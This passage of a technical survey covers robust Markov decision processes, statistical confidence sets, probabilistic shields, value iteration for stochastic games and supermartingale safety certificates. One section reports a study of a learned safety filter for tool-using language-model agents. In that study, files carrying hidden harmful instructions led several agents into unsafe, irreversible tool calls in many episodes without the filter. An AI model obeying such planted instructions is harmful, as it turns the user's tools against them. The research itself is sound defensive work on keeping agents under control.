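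*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes the same criticism of rectangular sets and proposes a model in which a few common factors determine all the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without any such structure, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. A designer can avoid this difficulty by enclosing the permitted tables in a larger rectangular set, but the resulting bound is looser.

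The recursion remains valid if the distributions for different controller actions in the same state depend on each other, but the best policy may then have to randomise, as it does when both players move at once. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes another class of uncertainty sets with linked rows that keeps the recursion valid.

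Assuming independence over time can also make the bound more pessimistic, because the adversary in the recursion may change the probabilities at every step, while the true ones are usually unknown but fixed. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui consider both versions. The fixed version seems hard to solve, so they solve the time-varying one to get an upper bound. In the alarm example the two versions have the same value, because the highest permitted probability of an alarm is the worst choice in every state and at every step.

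### How large the confidence sets must be

One common confidence set contains all distributions within a certain L1 distance of the observed frequencies. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If a row has n independent samples and k possible successors, there are R rows, and all the sets together must contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α, a sufficient radius is

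β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / α ) ).

The factor 2^k − 2 is the number of groups of successors whose combined probability could be misestimated, excluding the empty group and the group of all successors. The factor R is needed because a single wrong row can invalidate the bound.

With k = 2, R = 20 and α = 0.05, 1,000 samples per row give a radius of β = 0.116. With two successors, any increase in one probability is an equal decrease in the other, so each can be off by at most β/2. The upper bound for an estimated risk of 0.20 is therefore 0.258, or 0.218 with 10,000 samples per row.

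For rare events this set is needlessly large. If a hazard never occurs in 1,000 samples, the upper bound on its probability is still 5.8 per cent. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the exact distribution of the counts, reduce this bound to about 0.7 per cent at the same overall confidence. For an estimate of 20 per cent, they reduce the upper bound only from 25.8 to about 24.4 per cent.

### The worst distribution in the set

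With an L1 set, a sorting procedure finds the worst distribution, so no general optimisation program is needed. The procedure sorts the successors by their values V_n and moves probability from the safest to the riskiest until it has moved a total of β/2. If the safest successor runs out of probability first, the procedure continues with the next safest. It stops early if no further move would raise the expected value.

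Suppose a row has three possible successors with values 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and their probabilities estimated from the data are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The estimated risk is 0.15. With 1,000 samples and R and α as before, β is 0.125. The adversary moves 0.062 from the first successor to the third, although the third never appeared in the data, and the risk rises to about 0.206. The designer must therefore list every possible successor in advance, including those that have never occurred.

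The alarm example has eight rows with two successors each. The next table assumes that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities and that α = 0.05.

| Samples per row | Radius β | Four-step bound from N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.340 | 0.386 |
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 0.221 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.175 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.161 |
| exact probabilities | 0 | 0.155 |

Taking ten times as many samples reduces the excess over the exact value by a factor of just over three. If the sets contain the true transition probabilities, the excess is at most H · β, because each step adds at most β. This limit is often far above the actual excess. Keeping the limit below 1 per cent over the drone's 600 steps would require about 40 billion samples per row, even for a system with only eight rows.

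### Confidence over the data and risk over the run

A bound from data contains two probabilities:

P_data( worst-case risk over H steps ≤ V_H ) ≥ 1 − α.

The inner risk is calculated over future runs, with their noise and adversary, while the outer probability is over the random draw of the data. If many teams each collected their own log and computed a bound from it, at least about a fraction 1 − α of the bounds would be correct.

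Suppose α = 0.05 and V_H = 0.01. If a misleading log is counted as a certain violation, the overall probability of violating the rule, for one log and one run, is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 6 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Further runs do not average out the 0.05, because they all rely on the same log. If that log is misleading, the risk may be too high in every run.

The radius grows slowly as α is reduced, since α appears inside a logarithm. With 20 rows and two successors, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.0005 increases the radius by 30 per cent, which about 70 per cent more data would offset. There is therefore little reason to accept an α larger than the risk being bounded.

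### Software agents as unknown controllers

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies robust dynamic programming to software agents built on language models. Such an agent calls tools, for example to read a file or send a message, and some calls, such as deleting a database, cannot be undone. The model is too large to analyse and its operator may replace it within months, but agents produce logs.

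The state of such an agent is in principle its whole transcript, which grows without limit. Baheri and Wei reduce it to a short list of Boolean facts, such as whether the agent has write permission or has already made an irreversible call. A fact that stays true after a harmful call serves the same purpose as the automaton state F. The actions are types of tool calls, and one of them, "halt", hands control to a person and ends the task safely.

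A filter specifies which calls it permits in each state. For a given filter, the recursion is

V_(n+1)(s) = max over permitted u of max over p in C(s, u) of Σ p(s′) · V_n(s′),

with the value 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. It resembles the check for a set of permitted actions in the previous section, except that the adversary's only choice is now the distribution p.

Baheri and Wei's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the logs, the true risk is at most V_n(s) for every state s, every horizon n up to H and every controller that takes only permitted actions. The controller may use the entire transcript and randomise. Because the bound covers every such controller, a new model can replace the old one without a new calculation. The designer can choose the filter using the same logs, because whether the confidence sets contain the true transition probabilities does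 not depend on the filter. Baheri and Wei begin by permitting every action, then forbid one at a time until the bound falls within the risk budget. This always succeeds, since a filter that permits only "halt" has no risk.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Given the listed facts and the current call, the rest of the transcript has no influence on what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, and halting is always possible and safe.
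- The designer's list of possible outcomes for each call is complete.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever controller makes the call.

The last assumption excludes environments that adapt to the agent's identity. The first is the hardest to justify. If the distribution of the next state can differ by at most ζ in L1 distance between transcripts with the same facts, the bound rises by at most H · ζ/2. Keeping this increase to at most 1 per cent over ten steps requires ζ to be at most 0.002. Measuring a difference this small would take millions of samples per row, so for most systems the designer has to justify such a ζ from knowledge of the software.

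Logs from a working agent raise another statistical problem, because how often the agent makes a call can depend on earlier results. If an agent repeats a call until it works, and each attempt works with probability 1/2, the share of successes in one such series averages 69 per cent. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size for each row before looking at the logs, use exactly that many samples from their start and discard the rest. If a row has too few samples, its confidence set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes.

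### Results on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid whose true probabilities they knew. The agent had to cross it in 16 steps without entering a block of nine unsafe cells, and its moves slipped with probability 0.16. From 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10 per cent, they obtained a filter with a bound of 7.2 per cent, compared with a true worst-case risk of 0.9 per cent. The bound for the same filter fell from 18.9 per cent with 3,000 episodes to 2.3 per cent with 120,000.

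Part of the looseness came from discarding samples. The filter forbade 50.5 per cent of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5 per cent if it could have used all the data. The researchers also drew 100 new logs at each of two sizes and built a filter from each log. The true risk stayed below the bound every time, as expected with sets this wide.

The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to make an authorised change within ten calls. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did anything harmful, so they contained no examples of the hazards. The table compares five filters built from these logs.

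| Filter | Computed risk | Risk with the worst controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| estimated probabilities used as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| check of the logged agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| forbid whatever occurred fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| robust recursion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

As with the log without skids, the first filter wrongly gives unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it blocks nothing. The robust filter treats calls that never occurred as completely uncertain and blocks those that could lead to harm. With all five filters, the competent agent completed 99 per cent of its tasks.

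The robust bound of 0.00 suggests that an incomplete list of possible outcomes would be a more serious fault here than a small sample. With 4,000 samples per row, a listed outcome that never occurs is still given a probability of about 3 per cent. The computed risk can therefore be this close to zero only if the permitted calls have almost no listed route to harm.

The researchers then tested seven controllers with and without a filter built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent, and the others were three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to do something harmful. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent, depending on the controller. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe.

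For the largest model, the hidden instruction led to harm in 31 of 39 attacked episodes without the filter and in none with it, while the success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. The filter raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because after a refusal the model went back to obtain the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, in its non-random setting, never completed the task with or without the filter.

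If a controller has no unsafe outcomes in 150 episodes, its unsafe rate under the test conditions is below about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For all 1,050 episodes together the limit is 0.29 per cent, but this applies to the average of the seven controllers, so one could have a rate of 2 per cent if the others had a rate of zero. The largest model under attack had only 39 episodes, so its limit is about 7 per cent. The scripted agent's 150 episodes provide no evidence about the filter's effect, because that agent was never unsafe without the filter either.

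None of these limits applies to a different kind of attack. The theorem covers other attacks if its assumptions hold, but the episodes cannot confirm those assumptions for a real file system. Baheri and Wei built the simulation and chose the facts that describe it, so they could make the two fit. They also tested whether the next state depended on the previous state, given the current state and call. They found no dependence with the full list of facts, but when they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected dependence in four of seven rows. They point out that such a test can refute a list of facts but never prove it sufficient.

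### Other filters learned from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence sets with a DFA and a risk budget that the controller can divide between the possible next states. The controller proposes an action and a budget for each next state. Each budget must be at least the computed worst-case risk from that state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected budget, under the worst distribution in the confidence set, is no larger than the current budget. In the alarm example with η = 0.24, the controller can therefore reserve the spare budget for N, which allowed a second brisk move in the previous section.

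They prove that every policy that passes the shield is safe for all distributions in the sets and that, under mild conditions, the shield excludes no safe policy. The safety guarantee holds for the real system at the confidence level the data support. Their method does not yet allow a second player, and they leave stochastic games to future work. It also needs a simulator that can supply samples for every state and action, whereas Baheri and Wei use whatever data the agent logged.

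In the experiments, each row had between 10 and 20,000 samples. With too few samples, no shield could meet the required threshold in one version of Pacman. Point estimates yielded a shield at every sample size, but these shields often missed the threshold when there were few samples. The researchers estimated each safety probability from 15 episodes and averaged over three training runs, which is enough to reveal large failures but not to confirm precisely that a shield meets the threshold.

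They also address successors that nobody has listed. No amount of data can prove that an unseen transition is impossible, since its probability might be tiny. But if the designer knows that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, enough samples can rule out the unseen ones at a given confidence level. If every sample gives the same successor, about 150 samples are enough to rule out any other with a probability of 5 per cent or more, at the confidence level used above. For a minimum of 0.1 per cent, about 7,400 samples are needed.

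Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the shield while the agent is still training. They compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one has a guarantee for a finite amount of data, and they use a different one by default. The agent takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the shield permits it, because a restrictive early shield could otherwise prevent it from ever collecting the data needed to relax the restrictions.

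Their shield judges each state separately, so its threshold does not limit the risk of the whole run, as with the simple test in the previous section. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) makes this point about standard probabilistic shields. In an aircraft task, the threshold was 5 per cent but the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The final policy's risk was 40.1 per cent when the shield looked 75 steps ahead and zero when it looked 100 steps ahead. The method can still reduce risk greatly. In a task near a gravity well, the risk fell from 99.2 per cent without a shield to about 4 per cent, similar to the 4.5 per cent for a shield given the true probabilities.

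For continuous systems, Reed and Lahijanian (2025) derive intervals from a regression model of the dynamics, according to Baheri and Wei's comparison of methods. The uncertainty may also lie in the sensors. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, assume that the dynamics are known and estimate from labelled data how often a learned perception system misreads the state. Their shield keeps a set of beliefs about the true state that includes every belief compatible with the readings so far. Its guarantee has the same two levels: with high probability over the training data, every permitted action meets a lower bound on the probability of staying safe over a finite horizon.

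## Long and unlimited horizons

In the alarm example, the best controller keeps the risk over four steps from N at 0.1548, but over an unlimited run the risk is 1. Whatever the two players do, the system moves from N to A with probability at least 0.1 and stays in A with probability at least 0.2, so two alarms in a row eventually happen. If the controller follows its computed policy and the adversary always pushes, the risk is 0.93 after 50 steps and 0.995 after 100.

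A bound for H steps does not cover step H + 1, and the policy behind it does not account for later steps. For example, the alarm controller may act briskly in N with one step left, even though this can leave the system in A. A drone following a one-minute policy may end the minute just inside its limit and moving outwards.

Restarting the policy every H steps adds risk each time. An unbroken 40-step run from N has a risk of 88 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for ten separate four-step runs, because some four-step stretches of the unbroken run begin in A. If the drone's risk is at most 1 per cent per minute, it can still reach 45 per cent over an hour, and it could be higher if any minute begins in a state where the 1 per cent limit does not hold.

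A bound for all time is only useful if the system can come to a safe end or move steadily away from danger. A drone that follows a vehicle forever does neither, and because its noise has no upper limit, a gust large enough to cause a failure eventually comes, however good the controller is. A delivery flight, by contrast, ends with a landing, and its designer may want to bound the total risk without knowing how many steps the flight will take.

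### Stopping when the values stop changing

Value iteration is the obvious way to compute V_∞, the risk over an unlimited run. It repeats the finite-horizon recursion until the values hardly change. The values V_n approach V_∞ from below, so stopping early gives a cautious estimate of the probability of completing a task but understates the risk of breaking a safety rule.

Suppose a machine breaks its rule with probability one in ten million at each step, and a program stops once a round changes the values by less than one in a million. The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0000001, so the program stops there and reports almost no risk. The true long-run risk is 1, and the risk passes one half after about 7 million steps. A relative tolerance, which stops the program once a round changes the value by less than a millionth of its current size, still stops it too early, after about 950,000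 rounds, with a reported risk of 9 per cent.

Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* that the tools of the time stopped in this way and could therefore return arbitrarily wrong results. The only guarantee then available for games required a number of rounds exponential in the number of states, which they considered infeasible even for small games.

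### Iterating from above

A second sequence, U_n, that approaches V_∞ from above would bound the remaining error. It starts with U_0 = 0 in states from which no path leads to F and U_0 = 1 everywhere else, and it uses the same Bellman operator. Then V_n ≤ V_∞ ≤ U_n in every round, and the program can stop when V_n and U_n are close. This method is called bounded value iteration or interval iteration.

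The difficulty is that U_n may never come down. Suppose the adversary can either wait in place or strike. A strike causes harm with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to a safe end. The true risk is 1/2, and the lower sequence reaches it after one round. The upper sequence follows

U_(n+1) = max(U_n, 1/2),

so it starts at 1 and stays there. In the calculation, waiting always appears to be worth 1, because the value of waiting is the value of the state itself. But an adversary that waits forever never causes any harm.

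Every number x between 1/2 and 1 satisfies x = max(x, 1/2). The true risk is the smallest solution, 1/2. The iteration from below reaches this value, while the iteration from above stops at the largest solution, 1.

The cause is an end component, a set of states in which the players could together keep the run forever, moving from any state in the set to any other. If only the adversary has choices, as when a designer checks a fixed controller, the program can merge each end component into a single state and delete the option of staying. All states in such a component carry the same risk, because the adversary can move from any of them to the exit it prefers.

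In a game, the controller may block the way to an exit. For example, the controller might have to send the system from a corridor into a left or a right room, where the adversary can either strike or send it back. A strike causes harm with probability 0.3 in the left room and 0.6 in the right, and otherwise the run ends safely. The controller always chooses the left room, so the risk is 0.3 from the corridor and the left room, but 0.6 from the right room. Merging the corridor and both rooms into one state would give a risk of 0.6 for all three.

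### Lowering a loop to its best exit

Kelmendi and colleagues solved this problem for turn-based games, in which only one player moves in each state. The leader-follower game fits this form if we treat each pair of a state and a controller action as an additional state, in which the adversary moves.

Their algorithm updates both sequences and then corrects the upper one. It uses the lower values to guess which of the controller's actions are poor, and temporarily ignores those actions. In the example, it ignores the move to the right room as soon as the lower values are 0.6 there and 0.3 in the left room. It then looks for loops among the remaining actions, finds the one between the corridor and the left room, and lowers the upper values of both to 0.3, the upper value of the adversary's best exit. They call this step deflating.

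The guess may be wrong in early rounds, but the lowered values are still upper bounds. The controller never has to leave a loop, so the adversary must leave it to do harm, and it cannot gain more than the best exit offers. Merging the states would be riskier, because the program could not undo the merge after a wrong guess.

The two sequences usually meet only in the limit. Suppose a strike causes harm, ends the run safely or has no effect, each with probability 1/3. The lower values are then 0, 1/3, 4/9, 13/27, and the deflated upper values are 1, 2/3, 5/9, 14/27, and so on. Their difference shrinks to a third of its previous size in each round. After 13 rounds it is below one in a million, and the program stops with a guaranteed result.

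The proof that the sequences always meet is by contradiction. Suppose the upper values settle above the true ones, and consider the states where the gap is largest. An action's value is an average over its successors, so an action with the largest gap can lead only to states with that same gap. The run could therefore stay among these states, so they contain a waiting loop. Deflating ties the value of that loop to an exit, and the states beyond the exit have a smaller gap, so the upper values would have to fall further.

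The extra work can be negligible or considerable. Kelmendi and colleagues compared their method with PRISM-games on the case studies that come with PRISM-games and one other model, at a precision of one in a million. They also tested a version that simulates runs and updates only the states on those runs. In each run, the players take the actions that currently look best. All times are in seconds.

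| Game | States | Loops | No guarantee | Guarantee, all states | Guarantee, simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm, first property | 62,245 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| mdsm, second property | 62,245 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 29 |
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| cloud, N = 5 | 8,842 | 4,421 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| cloud, N = 6 | 34,954 | 17,477 | 6 | 59 | 4 |

In the "cloud" model, which has thousands of loops, deflating took more than 80 per cent of the time. The simulating version was faster on the larger instance because it had to explore only 570 of the 34,954 states. For every game except the smaller cloud model, one of the two guaranteed versions came close to PRISM-games or beat it, but a user would not know in advance which to choose.

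### Faster convergence

Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo (2025), in *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*, avoid searching for loops. They label each action with the expected upper value of its successors. The width of a path is the smallest label along it, and the new upper value of a state is the width of the widest path to F that the adversary can secure against the controller. In the first wait-or-strike game, waiting has the label 1 and striking 1/2. Every path to F includes a strike, so the upper value drops to 1/2 immediately. They report that the method does particularly well on games with many loops and clearly outperforms other tools on one class of benchmarks.

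A different kind of delay arises when chance keeps the system undecided for a long time. Suppose each step causes harm with probability 0.01, ends the run safely with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. No player can wait here, and both sequences converge to 1/2, but they take 682 rounds to reach a precision of one in a million. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) extends a method that needs only one round for this system.

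Sound value iteration keeps track of two probabilities for each state s: reach_k(s), that the run enters F within k steps, and stay_k(s), that it is still undecided after k steps. If the system has no choices left to make, then

V_∞(s) ≤ reach_k(s) + stay_k(s) · u,

where u is the largest value of reach_k / (1 − stay_k) over all undecided states. This ratio is the sum of a geometric series. It describes the worst possible case, in which the run returns after every k steps to the most dangerous state and tries again. Using the smallest ratio gives a lower bound. In the example, the ratio after one step is 0.01/0.02 = 1/2, so both bounds are exact at once. For the machine that fails once in ten million steps, the ratio is 1, and the program finds the true limit in the first round.

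In games, the choices that maximise or minimise the combined formula depend on the number of steps, and waiting loops keep stay_k at 1, which leaves the ratio undefined. Azeem and colleagues handle both problems and prove that the bounds converge. On 40 game instances, their method needed fewer rounds than ordinary bounded value iteration in 10 cases, more in 10 and the same number in 20. They did not compare running times because their program is a prototype. The advantage is greatest on games with long random cycles, where it grows with the size of the instance.

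### When both players move at once

Simultaneous moves make the best exit harder to define. In the jamming game, a robot tries to cross a gap while an attacker has a jammer that works once. If the ground is slippery, a robot that tries to cross while the attacker holds back gets across, stays where it is or falls, each with probability 1/3. The robot's probability of success is then 1/2. Iteration from below gives 0, 0.25, 0.36 and so on, approaching 0.5. Iteration from above stays at 1, because the robot appears certain to succeed later if it waits.

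As before, the robot can always do slightly better by crossing less often, so no single way of crossing serves as the exit. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, therefore calculate what the robot gains if it waits almost all the time and crosses with a vanishingly small probability. If the robot nearly always waits, the attacker does best to hold back, since jamming would waste the jammer. The robot's gain then depends only on the value of crossing while the attacker holds back, which is 1/3 + U/3. Starting from U = 1, repeated updates give 2/3, then 5/9, and 1/2 in the limit.

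Their algorithm applies this idea to whole loops. It takes the best exit from any state in a loop, then repeats the search among the remaining states. They describe it as the first valid stopping criterion for games with simultaneous moves. Of the two earlier proposals they discuss, one could return supposed upper bounds that were below the true value. The other, apparently *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), does not converge if the game has waiting loops.

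A stopping criterion lets the program stop early on easier games, but it does not limit how long the program can run. Grobelna and colleagues cite games in which value iteration needs a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states.

### How hard these games are

For a fixed controller, only the adversary has choices, and a linear program finds the risk over an unlimited horizon in time polynomial in the size of the model. No polynomial-time method is known for turn-based games with two players. Deciding whether the risk exceeds a threshold lies in NP ∩ coNP, so both a "yes" and a "no" have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The proof is a good policy for one of the players, which the linear program can evaluate once it is fixed. *ARRIVAL* (2025), a study of a related problem, reports that the best known algorithm, which uses random choices, takes 2^(O(√n log n))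 time for n vertices. This grows more slowly than an exponential function but faster than any polynomial.

When players move simultaneously, a near-optimal policy may need probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponential space, so the policy no longer serves as a short proof. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) nevertheless show in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that approximating the value is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. In the previous result, the check also required an oracle for NP problems. If the risk is known not to be too close to the threshold, deciding whether it is above or below is again in NP ∩ coNP.

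The exact comparison remains harder, because the value of such a game can be irrational. Asadi and Chatterjee show that the comparison reduces to deciding whether certain polynomial equations and inequalities have real solutions. These results also cover long-run averages of rewards, a more general goal than reaching F, but none of them yields a fast program.

### Rounding errors

All the guarantees so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a program computes the risk of the one-in-ten-million machine as

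V_(n+1) = V_n + 0.0000001 · (1 − V_n)

and stores each value as a four-byte floating-point number. The values stop rising near 0.70, because each further increase is less than half the distance to the next number the format can represent. Even a program that waits for the values to stop changing completely would therefore report 70 per cent instead of 100.

*Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) proposes rounding every lower value down and every upper value up. The true value then always lies between them, but the two may stop changing before they are close enough. In the example, the lower value now stops at 0.5 and the upper value remains at 1. Eight-byte (double-precision) numbers make such stalls rarer but still possible. The paper reports that, for a competition in 2020, the model checker mcsta ran value iteration in double precision until the values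 stopped changing, and on some problems the error was still larger than the competition allowed.

Errors in the program are a separate risk. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) adds a machine-checked proof that covers both the algorithm and its rounding, and builds the verified code into mcsta. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), the solver outputs extra data that a small, verified program can use to check the answer. Both papers cover models with one player, and the second lists games as future work.

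### Certificates for all time

The answer can also be checked without any iteration. Let B be a function of the product state, and let ρ be the controller's policy. Suppose that

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state,
- B(s) ≥ 1 in F, and
- outside F, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(s) when the controller plays ρ(s), whatever action w the adversary takes.

The probability that the run ever enters F from s_0 is then at most B(s_0).

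To see why, stop each run when it enters F, and let B_n be the value of B after n steps. By the third condition, the expected value of B_n never rises, so it is at most B(s_0). But B_n is at least 1 on every run that has entered F by then and at least 0 on all others, so its expected value is at least the probability of having entered F within n steps. Therefore

P(F within n steps) ≤ E[B_n] ≤ B(s_0).

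The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound holds for all time. Memory does not help the adversary, because the third condition covers each of its actions in every state.

A quantity whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale, and B is often called a barrier certificate. In the first wait-or-strike game, setting B to 1/2 in the waiting state meets the conditions, because waiting leaves B unchanged and striking gives an expected value of exactly 1/2. The constant function 1 also meets them, so the stalled iteration gave a valid but uninformative bound.

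*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) includes a gambler who starts with 10 coins, wins one with probability 0.51 at each step and loses one with probability 0.49. The gambler must never run out. There is no upper limit on the number of coins, so a table of all states would be infinite. The function B(x) = (49/51)^x is 1 at zero coins, and its expected value stays the same at every step:

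0.51 · (49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49 · (49/51)^(x−1) = (49/51)^x.

The probability of ever going broke is therefore at most (49/51)^10, or about 67 per cent.

The paper also has a version in which a controller can set the probability of winning anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.75, the same method gives a risk of (1/3)^10, or less than 0.002 per cent. Now suppose an adversary can lower this probability by up to 0.05 at each step. B(x) = (3/7)^x then gives a bound, because its expected value stays the same if the adversary lowers the probability by the full 0.05 and falls otherwise. The risk is at most 0.021 per cent against every such adversary.

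If the risk over an unlimited run is 1, as in the alarm example, no certificate can give a lower figure. For a long but finite horizon, the third condition can allow the expected value to rise by a small amount c per step. The bound becomes

P(F within H steps) ≤ B(s_0) + c · H.

For the alarm example with the best controller, B can be 0 in N, 0.25 in A and 1 in F. From N, the expected value of B after one step is at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. From A it is 0.3, which is 0.05 more than the current value. With c = 0.05, the four-step risk from N is therefore at most 0.20, compared with the exact value of 0.1548. The calculation takes the same effort for any horizon, but the bound is useless from 20 steps onwards because it is then at least 1.

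### Neural certificates

Finding B is the hard part for continuous systems. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues represent B as a neural network in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). Their certificate covers reach-avoid tasks.

Suppose the required probability of success is 99 per cent. The certificate must be non-negative, at most 1 in every start state and at least 100 in the unsafe region. Until the system reaches the target or the certificate reaches 100, the certificate's expected value must fall by at least some fixed amount at each step. By the argument above, the probability that the certificate ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100. On the remaining runs the system must reach the target, because a non-negative quantity cannot keep falling on average forever. Requiring this decrease is stricter than the condition for a safety rule, which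 a system can satisfy by waiting forever.

A training program adjusts the network, and a verifier then checks the inequalities over the whole region of states, not just at sampled points. States where the inequalities fail are used for further training. The guarantee depends only on the final check, not on how the network was trained. The same procedure can also train the controller. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) builds controllers for longer tasks by combining policies for subtasks.

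Later certificates cover more kinds of rules. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines a certificate on the product of the system and a Büchi automaton. This certificate can bound the probability of satisfying a rule about infinite runs. Earlier supermartingale certificates could bound that probability only for reaching a target, staying safe or a combination of the two; for other rules about infinite runs, they could only prove that the probability is 1. The paper's automatic search for certificates requires a system and a controller that polynomial inequalities can describe, which excludes most neural controllers.

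These methods for continuous systems handle noise with a known distribution, not an adversary that chooses its actions. For games, *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives certificates that prove a policy keeps the run in a given region with a required probability, and shows that every memoryless policy has such a certificate. A neural certificate for a game would have to satisfy the falling condition for every adversary action, as the gambler's certificate does. For the drone, the verifier would then have to cover the vehicle's acceleration as well as the position and velocity.
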